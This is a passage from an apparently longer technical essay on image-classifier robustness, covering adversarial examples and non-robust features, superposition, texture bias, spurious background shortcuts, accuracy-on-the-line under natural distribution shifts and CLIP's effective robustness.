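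In one version, the target class was random. In the other, it was always the next class on the list, so every dog was labeled "frog".

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the next-class version, the new network got 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images right, compared with 10% for guessing. A network that learned from what people see in the images would do worse than guessing, because it would call every dog a frog. Only the perturbation connects the altered dogs with real frogs, so it must contain patterns that real frogs also have. If the attack had only exploited an accident in the first network's weights, the new network could not have learned from the perturbations how to recognize unaltered frogs.

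As a check, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiment with alterations made against an adversarially trained network. The new network's accuracy fell to 25.2% when the target classes were random and to 5.8% when each target was the next class.

The experiment shows that useful non-robust features exist and that networks can learn from them. It doesn't measure how heavily a network trained on ordinary images relies on them, since those images also contain visible features.

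The paper's definitions explain why ERM would use such features at all. With labels *y* of +1 or −1, a feature is any function *f* of the image, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if the first of these quantities is positive, and robustly useful if the second is:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big], \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big].$$

The ordinary training loss depends only on how well features predict the labels, so empirical risk minimization (ERM) does not favor a cat's ears over an invisible pattern that predicts "cat" equally well.

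### Features of the data or faults of the network

In the random-target version, the new network could learn partly from visible hints. An attack that pushes an image toward "frog" may also make it very slightly greener, and random labels have no other connection with visible features to offset this. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) tested for such hints by training a linear classifier on ten features known to be robust, which reached 23.5% accuracy. The new network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 63.3%, so after allowing for guessing, visible hints account for at least 13 of its 53 points above chance. (Goh compares 23.5% with 88%, but that is the Restricted ImageNet figure.) In the next-class version, the same classifier scored 6.8%, which is below chance, so the leak doesn't explain that result.

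Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that other adversarial examples contain no useful features. His attack pushes an image toward the target class for one network while keeping ten other networks on the correct answer. He then ran the next-class experiment with his own attack and with PGD:

| Attack | Altered images that also fool a new network | Test images given the correct label | Test images given the next class |
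|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

With his attack, the new network learned to label dogs as frogs. The perturbations exploited what he calls bugs, faults peculiar to one network. The first row also supports the original claim less strongly than the headline result does, because even with an ordinary ℓ∞ attack, the new network classified images by their visible features more often than by their invisible ones.

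Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they accept bugs exist. They had claimed only that fixing the bugs would not end adversarial vulnerability, because useful non-robust features would remain. They also point out that Nakkiran's examples fail to fool other networks. This fits their explanation that ordinary attacks succeed on networks the attacker has never seen because separately trained networks learn the same patterns from the data, even though they have different bugs.

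Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, used this difference to estimate how common each kind is. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network and checked whether the altered images also changed the answers of four other networks that differed only in their random starting weights. With ε = 1/255, 64% of the successful attacks hardly affected the other four, which suggests bugs. With the usual ε of 8/255, only 0.2% did. The method counts anything the networks share as a feature of the data, although networks of the same design could also share a fault. Even so, bugs seem to matter mainly for very weak attacks.

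Crawford and colleagues also tested a training method that favours weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. It removed many of the bugs and raised accuracy at ε = 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1%. At 8/255, accuracy stayed below 1%, as one would expect if the remaining attacks exploit useful features.

Nakkiran also gives an example in which training too long makes a network fragile. The task is to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones when 10% of the training labels are wrong. There is a classifier that withstands changes of 0.9 per pixel, and a network was robust after one pass through the data. By the time it had fitted almost all the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 could reverse most of its answers. As with the noise-fitting models in Bubeck and Sellke's law, the network did not have to become fragile to be accurate.

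### Images without the invisible patterns

If non-robust features cause the fragility, ordinary training on images without them should produce a robust network. Ilyas and colleagues built such a dataset with the help of an adversarially trained network. For each training image, they started from a different, randomly chosen image and changed it until the robust network's last layer of features responded as it did to the original. As a control, they built a second dataset from an ordinary network's features. They tested four CIFAR-10 networks against ℓ2 attacks:

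| Training | Standard accuracy | Attack with ε = 0.25 | Attack with ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, images from robust features | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images from ordinary features | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The third network got much of its robustness from the data alone. Rebuilding the images, rather than losing the non-robust features, probably caused most of the ten-point drop in its standard accuracy. The control, also trained on rebuilt images, lost almost eight points without becoming robust, only 2.3 points less than the third network.

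The robustness is also limited. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, a network trained on such a dataset kept only 2.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks with ε = 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the network had still learned non-robust features from images meant to contain none. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that this may happen because many non-robust features respond to small pieces of meaningful ones, such as a cat's whiskers, which would make it impossible to remove the brittle patterns and leave the rest.

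Later work also questions how useful non-robust features are. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), they help supervised classifiers but not models trained in other ways. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which these features mislead ordinary models and robust models do better. However, *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the original finding to medical images.

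Non-robust features can even be desirable. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, reversed adversarial training so that face-recognition networks would rely more on these features. An attacker could then recognizably reconstruct the faces of 6.5% of people from a network, down from 84%, and the networks were more accurate than those with earlier privacy defences. They were also easier to fool, a trade-off between privacy and robustness that accuracy figures don't reveal.

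### Packing, compression and dimension

Non-robust features are patterns in the data. Several newer explanations instead concern how a network represents those patterns internally.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) start from the idea that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. A layer with 20 units can store 100 features as overlapping directions if few are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, raising all of them by 0.1 raises the target by 0.5. The relabelling result also fits this account, since the perturbations would then be mixtures of useful features.

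Superposition is the explanation of adversarial examples that most resembles the optimized forest. The network has a limited number of dimensions, so training arranges its features to suit the combinations found in the training data, and the network is vulnerable to combinations that natural images never produce. In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition generally meant more vulnerability and that adversarial training reduced both. For a real image network, they had only indirect evidence that robust versions have less superposition, and they had no way to change superposition and observe the effect.

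Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used the overlaps between features in small networks to predict the best attack, and PGD found nearly the same one. Attacks also transferred better between networks with similar overlaps, with success rising from 5% to 98%. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't necessary for it. This is consistent with the task of Tsipras and colleagues, in which a simple weighted sum is fragile without any hidden layer.

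Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to combine the two accounts. In an artificial dataset with 30 robust and 70 non-robust features, adversarial training made the model drop exactly the 70 non-robust ones, so it had fewer features to represent. However, the design of the data more or less guaranteed this result, because the non-robust features never exceeded 0.2 and the attack was several times larger than that.

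Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural network* that networks are fragile because they use too little of each input. Their simplest theorem assumes *d* random examples, each with *d* values and its own class. A classifier that picks the nearest example withstands changes of about √(2*d*)/2, which is 39 for inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image. The theorem compares this with a network that must output exactly 1 for the right class and 0 for every other. To give 0 on all the other examples, the output for a class can depend only on the one direction perpendicular to all of those examples. A typical example extends only about one unit in that direction, so a change of about 2 is enough to fool the network, however large *d* is. The direction is part of a perfectly robust feature, so removing it from the data would be a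 mistake. The theorem requires those exact outputs, which real classifiers don't need to produce.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measured the dimension of the set of images that a network confidently assigns to one class. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this set varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of a class vary along about 20. A set that fills nearly all of the space is close to every image. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust. But the measurement starts with random noise and alters it only until the network is confident. In a fragile network this takes little change, so the result is still mostly noise, which varies in every dimension. The high dimension may be another symptom of fragility rather than its cause.

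### Texture and shape

Shortcut features such as texture are easier to study than invisible patterns, because people can see them. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) used images whose shape and texture indicate different classes, such as a cat with elephant skin. When people's answers matched one of the two classes, they matched the shape 96% of the time. For ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet, the figure was only 22%.

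They then used style transfer to repaint every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless for classification. A prediction counts as correct here if the right class is among the network's five best guesses:

| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on restyled images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 16.4% |
| Restyled | 82.6% | 79.0% |

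A network that learns from shape can also classify ordinary photographs, but training on ordinary photographs hardly helps it classify restyled ones. Training on restyled images also raised the share of choices based on shape from 22% to 81%.

Giving up texture entirely lowers accuracy substantially, because textures help to identify objects. Training on both kinds of image lowered the accuracy of the network's single best guess by only 1.5 points, and the mean corruption error fell from 76.7 to 69.3. Further training on ordinary images then brought accuracy to 76.7%, slightly above the original 76.1%. However, the greater robustness may not come from relying on shape. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, found no clear relationship between shape bias and robustness, and credited the improvement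 to the variety of styles.

Training for accuracy also does not inevitably produce texture bias. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2020) found that networks learn to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture when the labels are based on shape. Much of the bias came from the usual training on small random crops, which often cut off an object's outline. Less severe cropping, together with colour changes, noise and blur, produced networks that mostly chose shape over texture. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) reports that a much larger and more accurate model chose shape over texture 87% of the time.

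In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the original test because it forces networks to choose between two conflicting cues. They instead removed shape, texture or colour from images and measured how much accuracy fell. By this measure, the networks rely mostly on local shape, meaning small outlines and edges.

### Birds on the wrong background

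In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) created Waterbirds, a dataset with a known shortcut. It consists of photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds.

| Bird | Training images on water | Training images on land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbird | 184 | 3,498 |

The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images. An ordinary network averaged 97.3% accuracy on new images with the same proportions, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. HOT predicts this selectivity, in which a system does well on common cases and poorly on rare ones.

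Optimizing the networks less thoroughly made them rely on the background more, presumably because networks learn the background first. A strong penalty on large weights reduced worst-case accuracy to 21.3%, and stopping training early reduced it to 6.7%. Both also lowered average accuracy.

One can instead optimize for the worst combination. The method, group distributionally robust optimization, minimizes

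$$\max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_g}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big],$$

where *D*_g is the distribution of images in combination *g*. With the strong penalty, it raised worst-case accuracy to 84.6% at an average of 96.6%. That is 0.7 points below the ordinary network's average and almost 25 points above its worst case. Like the risk-averse planner of the forest, this method only reweights cases already in the data, and it needs to know which images belong to which combination.

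A larger model can make the problem worse. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues gave rare combinations of bird and background extra weight in training. Larger models still had a higher error on those combinations, even though their average error was lower. The researchers argue that a large model can learn the background and memorize the exceptions, while a smaller one has to learn something about the birds.

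### Why training prefers the shortcut

ERM can favour a shortcut when the shortcut predicts the label more reliably than the object does. Suppose the two classes are equally common, the background indicates the right class 95% of the time, and the network can recognize the bird itself with 90% accuracy. If the errors are independent, the most accurate classifier weights each cue by the logarithm of its odds of being right, which is ln 19 ≈ 2.9 for the background and ln 9 ≈ 2.2 for the bird. It therefore follows the background whenever the two cues disagree, which makes it right 95% of the time overall but always wrong when the background is misleading. A classifier that used only the bird would be 90% accurate on every background.

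Now suppose the network learns to recognize birds with 98% accuracy. The weight on the bird rises to ln 49 ≈ 3.9, and the best classifier always follows the bird. Accuracy rises from 95% to 98% on average, and from 0% to 98% on images with misleading backgrounds. Real networks combine stronger and weaker evidence, so the change would be more gradual. But the example shows that a shortcut does the most harm when the intended feature is hard to learn, and that better recognition can improve both accuracy and robustness.

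Training data alone generally don't show which cue will remain predictive when conditions change. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper in favour of causal methods, that identifying it requires further information, such as knowledge of how the data came about.

Gradient training also favors simple features over complex ones. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) placed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck, so that both halves indicated the label. The trained networks ignored the vehicle. Randomizing the digits reduced their accuracy to chance, while randomizing the vehicles hardly changed it. Networks also used only the simple feature in artificial data where a simple and a complex feature were equally reliable, so greater accuracy can't explain this preference.

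Part of the reason is that the first feature a network learns slows the learning of others. With the usual logistic loss, an image's contribution to each update is proportional to the probability the network still gives to the wrong answer. This probability is 0.5 at the start and 0.05 once the background makes the network 95% sure of the right answer, so the image then contributes only a tenth as much to learning about the bird. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves a related result for a small network whose data contain robust features in a few places and non-robust ones in many. Ordinary training mainly learns the non-robust features, and adversarial training reverses this.

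### Features learned but underused

A network can know what a duck looks like and still pay too much attention to the water. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by keeping everything an ordinary network had learned except its last layer, which turns features into an answer with a simple weighted sum. They refitted that layer on a small set of images in which all four combinations were equally common:

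| Network on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.1% | 74.9% |
| Last layer refitted on held-out images | 94.2% | 92.9% |
| Last layer refitted on training images | 97.0% | 90.2% |

The ordinary network does better here than Sagawa and colleagues' because it was trained differently. The last layer only computes a weighted sum, so it can't recognize birds unless the earlier layers already represent the features that distinguish them. The network must therefore have learned the intended features in ordinary training, and the fault was largely in how the last layer weighted them. This also qualifies Shah and colleagues' result, since a network's earlier layers can represent a feature without it affecting the network's answers.

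Refitting lowers average accuracy when the background remains a good guide to the label, as expected from the test for a tradeoff. The average fell by 3.9 points in one version and 1.1 in the other. The drop almost disappears with a better pretrained network. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, reached 97% accuracy on the worst combination, so the average must have been at least as high.

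These repairs require someone to know about the shortcut and collect examples that contradict it, so they do little against shortcuts nobody has noticed.

Weaker evidence suggests that networks already have the features they need for blurred images. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) trained an ImageNet transformer further on blurred photographs. Accuracy on new blurred images rose from 64.9% to 75.3%, with little change on clean ones. By one measure, the network's internal features responded to blur much as before. But the training adjusted the whole network, and the measure could easily have missed a small but important change.

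### Equal accuracy, different weaknesses

If accuracy alone determined how fragile a model is, equally accurate models should be about equally fragile. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 models on ImageNet, varying only the random seed (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020). They then ran stress tests on the models to check behaviour that the ordinary test set doesn't cover.

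| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across the copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Greatly reduced contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The copies performed almost identically on ordinary images, but on pixelated ones the best and worst of 50 would typically be about 11 points apart. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. Many solutions satisfy the training data and objective equally well, and which one a network learns depends on chance. It is therefore possible to choose a more robust copy without losing accuracy on ordinary images.

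Choosing the best seed would help little, because even the best copy would misclassify about three quarters of the pixelated images. A group of larger networks trained on more data averaged 86.2% accuracy on ordinary images and 55.5% on pixelated ones, a far bigger improvement than any seed provided.

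## New test sets on which more accurate models are also more robust

Deployed models are more often given unaltered photographs that differ slightly from their training data than artificially altered ones, such as pixelated or low-contrast images. On these unaltered photographs, the relation between accuracy and robustness is surprisingly regular. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original collection procedures as closely as they could.

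### Two rebuilt test sets

For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 images from the same collection of tiny web pictures as the original, and two of the researchers labelled them according to the original instructions. For ImageNet, they downloaded photographs from Flickr, uploaded in about the same years as the originals, and paid online workers to select the ones that showed each class. The result, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images. They then tested existing types of model, trained on the old training sets, on the new images:

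| Dataset | Model | Original test set | New test set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Network trained with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Early convolutional network | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (no deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
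| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors (no deep network) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |

Every model did worse on the new test sets than on the old ones, but the ranking hardly changed. On average, each additional point of accuracy on the old CIFAR-10 test set came with 1.7 additional points on the new one. For ImageNet the figure was 1.1.

Overfitting to the old test images doesn't seem to explain the drops, even though researchers had been tuning models on those images for almost ten years. If it did, the newest models, which come from the most rounds of tuning, should have improved less on the new images than on the old ones, but they improved more. Chance can't explain the drops either, because with 10,000 images it changes a model's accuracy by only about one point. Recht and colleagues concede that their test would miss a kind of overfitting that lowers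 every model's accuracy by the same number of points.

Their preferred explanation, for which they have some evidence, is that the new images are slightly harder. They recorded what share of workers had selected each ImageNet candidate, then built three test sets from the same pool, all with correct labels. On the set that matched the original's selection rates, which is the one in the table, accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original. On a set of images that at least 70% of workers had selected, it was 3.2 points lower, and on the most frequently selected images it was 2.1 points higher. The matched set is probably also a bit harder than intended. Only about ten workers judged a typical image, so some images must have been included because their measured selection rate was high by chance.

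The models were therefore sensitive to how people chose the photographs, a seemingly minor detail. Recht and colleagues also tested people on CIFAR-10, who did about equally well on the old and new images, including those that were hardest for the models.

### The line

Taori and colleagues found the same pattern on other natural shifts. For the 78 ordinarily trained models in their comparison, standard accuracy predicted accuracy almost perfectly on ImageNetV2 and nearly as well on ObjectNet, a set of images of everyday objects seen from unusual angles and against random backgrounds.

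*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to transformers. The table gives some of the results. R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that a straight line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
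| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes with images from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

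Training for longer, changing a model's size or using between 1% and 80% of the training images only moved models along the line for CIFAR-10.2.

The fits use the probit scale, which converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. An accuracy of 84.1% becomes 1, and 97.7% becomes 2. On this scale, the four CIFAR-10 models in the first table lose between 0.44 and 0.48 on the new test set, and the four ImageNet models lose between 0.31 and 0.37.

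Recht and colleagues offer a simple model that would produce such a pattern. Each image has a difficulty, normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each classifier has a skill *s*. If the classifier gets an image right with probability Φ(*s* − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, its overall accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

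When the new images are harder on average but just as varied in difficulty, every classifier's accuracy falls by the same amount on the probit scale. A drop of 0.45 lowers one classifier's accuracy from 84.1% to 70.9% and a better one's from 97.7% to 93.9%.

### The test for cause

Whether the better models are less fragile depends on how one measures the drop in accuracy. In percentage points, the best CIFAR-10 network loses much less accuracy than the random-features model. But the best network's error rate nearly triples, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the weaker model's nearly doubles. On the probit scale, the two models lose about the same amount.

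By any of these measures, the central prediction of highly optimized tolerance fails for this kind of shift. When the sparks moved on the strip of trees, the optimized layout did worse than equal cells. On the rebuilt test sets, the more accurate model still does better, usually by a wider margin in percentage points than before the shift.

The same networks can have no resistance at all to adversarial attack, and Miller and colleagues have a plausible account of the difference. They consider two classes with opposite means and normally distributed noise. The shift multiplies the signal by α and the noise by γ, and also moves the means in a random direction. For any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction, they prove that

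$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy})\approx\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{standard accuracy}),$$

with an error that shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. As with random noise, a shift in a random direction does little harm, whereas an attacker can choose the direction, and then standard accuracy no longer predicts the result. Nature, on this account, is usually not an attacker. The theorem is about a toy problem, but it fits the observation by Recht and colleagues that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network lay almost exactly on the same line as ordinary ones. Its training had protected it in directions that the new photographs didn't take.

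### Measuring robustness beyond accuracy

If most models lie on a line, a high score on new images may show only that a model is accurate. Taori and colleagues therefore define effective robustness as

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\text{acc}_1(f)),$$

where acc₁ is the accuracy of model *f* on the standard test set, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one, and β is the line fitted to ordinary models.

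For ImageNetV2, the line that Recht and colleagues fitted in plain percentages is

$$\beta = 1.11\times\text{acc}_1 - 20.2.$$

It predicts 66.7% for ResNet-152, which has a standard accuracy of 78.3%. The network scored 67.0%, so its effective robustness is only 0.3 points. A model with 76.2% standard accuracy should score 64.4%. If it scored 70% instead, its effective robustness would be 5.6 points.

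A model can have high effective robustness and still be a bad choice, because the method used to train it may lower accuracy on both the original and the new test set. Taori and colleagues found this with adversarial training when they tested whether models classified neighbouring video frames correctly. On one of two video datasets, adversarially trained models were on average 6.7 points above the line. But for ResNet-50, adversarial training lowered accuracy on the worst frames by an average of 8.5 points. The results were better on ImageNet-R, which consists of paintings, sculptures and other renditions. One adversarially trained model was 22.7 points above the line there, and 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. This agrees with what Hesse and colleagues report about sketches and silhouettes.

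On ImageNetV2, few models were clearly above the line, and the notable ones were trained on far more data. Their effective robustness was still small, at 2.1 points for a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes and 1.5 points for networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures. Another network, trained on 300 million images, was slightly below the line.

### CLIP rises above the line

The first large departure came in 2021 with CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images and their accompanying text from the web. CLIP learns to match each image with its text. To classify an image, it compares the image with the written names of the classes, so it can classify ImageNet images without training on ImageNet's labelled examples, which researchers call zero-shot classification.

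*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP and reported that its zero-shot models closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on seven natural shifts. The best of them scored 76.2% on ImageNet, about the same as an ordinary ResNet-101. CLIP models lose about six points on ImageNetV2, while most ImageNet models lose about twelve, so CLIP is close to the hypothetical model with 5.6 points of effective robustness.

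The next experiment in the CLIP paper is better evidence for the theory than anything in the rebuilt test sets. The team kept CLIP's features and fitted a linear classifier to them with ImageNet's training set. Standard accuracy rose by 9.2 points, to 85.4%. Accuracy also rose on ImageNetV2, but it fell on four of the other shifts:

- ImageNet-R: 4.7 points
- ObjectNet: 3.8 points
- ImageNet Sketch, which consists of black-and-white drawings: 2.8 points
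- ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that had fooled an earlier network: 1.9 points

On the remaining two, the change was insignificant. The features were the same before and after, so the losses must come from fitting the classifier to ImageNet. The classifier kept more of its effective robustness when the team used only a few examples per class, and this advantage faded as they added more. Here, optimizing for one set of conditions does make a model somewhat worse under others, as in the forest, and keeping the robustness means giving up some standard accuracy. But the effect is modest, since the fitted classifier gained more on ImageNet than it lost on any of the shifts.

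CLIP's robustness also has limits. It correctly classified only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, fewer than a simple linear classifier working on raw pixels. Its developers searched the training data and found almost no images that looked like MNIST digits.

### Variety rather than captions

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, so its robustness could have come from the amount or variety of its training data, the captions, the method of matching images to text, or the use of written class names. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these possible causes in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

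The amount of data was already an unlikely cause, because Taori and colleagues had cut the ImageNet training set to as little as a thirty-second of its size and found that accuracy fell but effective robustness did not change. To test whether captions were the cause, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained one model on the images with this text, as CLIP is trained, and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. The model trained with captions fell roughly on the line for ordinary ImageNet models.

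They also ran the reverse experiment, starting with 15 million varied web images with captions. They trained a network on the images alone, then made class labels by searching the captions for class names. This method needs no language model, yet it came close to CLIP-style training on the same data. They conclude that variety in the training images is the main cause and that captions help only indirectly, by letting researchers use varied images that nobody has labelled.

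The evidence on captions may not apply to CLIP, because the best model trained on the recovered captions was only 31.5% accurate on ImageNet. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) takes the opposite view, and *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the cause an open question. But variety in the training data also explains the failure on MNIST, which captions alone do not.

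If Fang and colleagues are right, CLIP is robust partly because its training data covers more conditions, so fewer are unexpected. The forest planner could similarly collect records of sparks from many more places. That would improve the forecast, but it wouldn't show that a model can cope with conditions unlike any in its data.

### The models of 2026

No one seems to have published results on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet for the largest models of 2025 and 2026. The closest substitute is a set of 24 visual puzzles in *AdaLoop* (2026), such as counting points, completing jigsaws and folding shapes. The puzzles come in a standard version and an "out-of-distribution" version.

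| Model | Standard puzzles | Out-of-distribution puzzles | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 80.6% | 12.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.6% | 73.0% | 14.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.3% | 48.7% | 22.6 |

Two weaker models solved about 30% of the standard puzzles and fewer than 15% of those in the second version. The top three models rank in the same order on both versions, and the best model loses the fewest points, much as on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set. But these models were not trained on the standard version, so the second version may be harder for them rather than less familiar.

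### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues looked for exceptions and found some. One is Camelyon17, where models have to detect breast cancer in tissue samples from a hospital that isn't in the training data. Models with 95% standard accuracy scored anywhere from 50% (chance) to 95% on the new hospital's samples. Another is CIFAR-10 images with random noise added, where R² fell to 0.44. R² rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images, as their theory predicts.

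In these cases accuracy is a poor guide to robustness, but raising it doesn't make models less robust. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases where it does. They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 and retrained only the last layer of each, for one to ten passes through the data. In nearly every network, further passes slightly raised standard accuracy and lowered accuracy at the new hospital. They also trained classifiers in groups of 24, with a penalty for relying on the same features, to get a wider range of classifiers. Among these, accuracy at the new hospital first rose with standard accuracy and then fell.

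They argue that earlier studies missed this because of their choice of models. When they kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes and put all ten networks in one plot, the downward slopes disappeared. The classifiers had similar standard accuracies but very different accuracies on shifted data, so the points formed a vertical band, as an earlier study had reported. Many studies also keep only the model with the best standard accuracy of each type, which removes the models that would reveal a trade-off.

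Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds. Their criticism of earlier studies is convincing, but their own selection of models is also unusual, because the clearest slopes come from classifiers trained with a penalty that pushed them away from the most accurate solution. They also point out that methods that use additional knowledge of the task exceed both the best standard accuracy and the best accuracy on shifted data in their Camelyon17 experiments. The trade-off they found therefore occurs with ordinary training, but the task doesn't make it unavoidable.

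### Wrong labels and irrelevant features

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identify conditions under which the line slopes downward. They trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was a shortcut for the label, and in some runs they added label noise with probability 0.5. Among networks that fitted all the noisy labels, standard and shifted accuracy were inversely related. Without the noise, the relation was positive despite the shortcut. It was also positive, though weaker, when the labels were noisy but early stopping, stronger regularization or a narrower network kept the model from fitting them all.

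To memorize a wrong label, a model has to use something that distinguishes that example from its neighbours, and irrelevant "nuisance" features can do this. Suppose a linear classifier gives every input in the positive class a score between 0 and 1, and memorization has left a weight of 0.01 on each of 100 irrelevant features. If conditions change so that each of these features moves by 0.5 in the harmful direction, the score falls by 0.5 and some of the inputs are still classified correctly. With 1,000 such features, the score falls by 5 and all of them are misclassified. Adversarial attacks exploit the same weighted sum, except that here the change in conditions, rather than an attacker, moves the features.

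More data can make this worse, because at a fixed rate of noise a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorize. In their artificial linear task, a larger training set raised standard accuracy and lowered accuracy on shifted data, which passes the test for cause. The effect requires a model that fits its noisy labels completely and a shift that lines up with the harmful weights. The satellite experiment also used an extreme amount of noise, affecting half the labels. Stopping training earlier restores the positive relation between standard and shifted accuracy, as it restored adversarial robustness in Rice and colleagues' experiments.

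### Averages that hide a reversal

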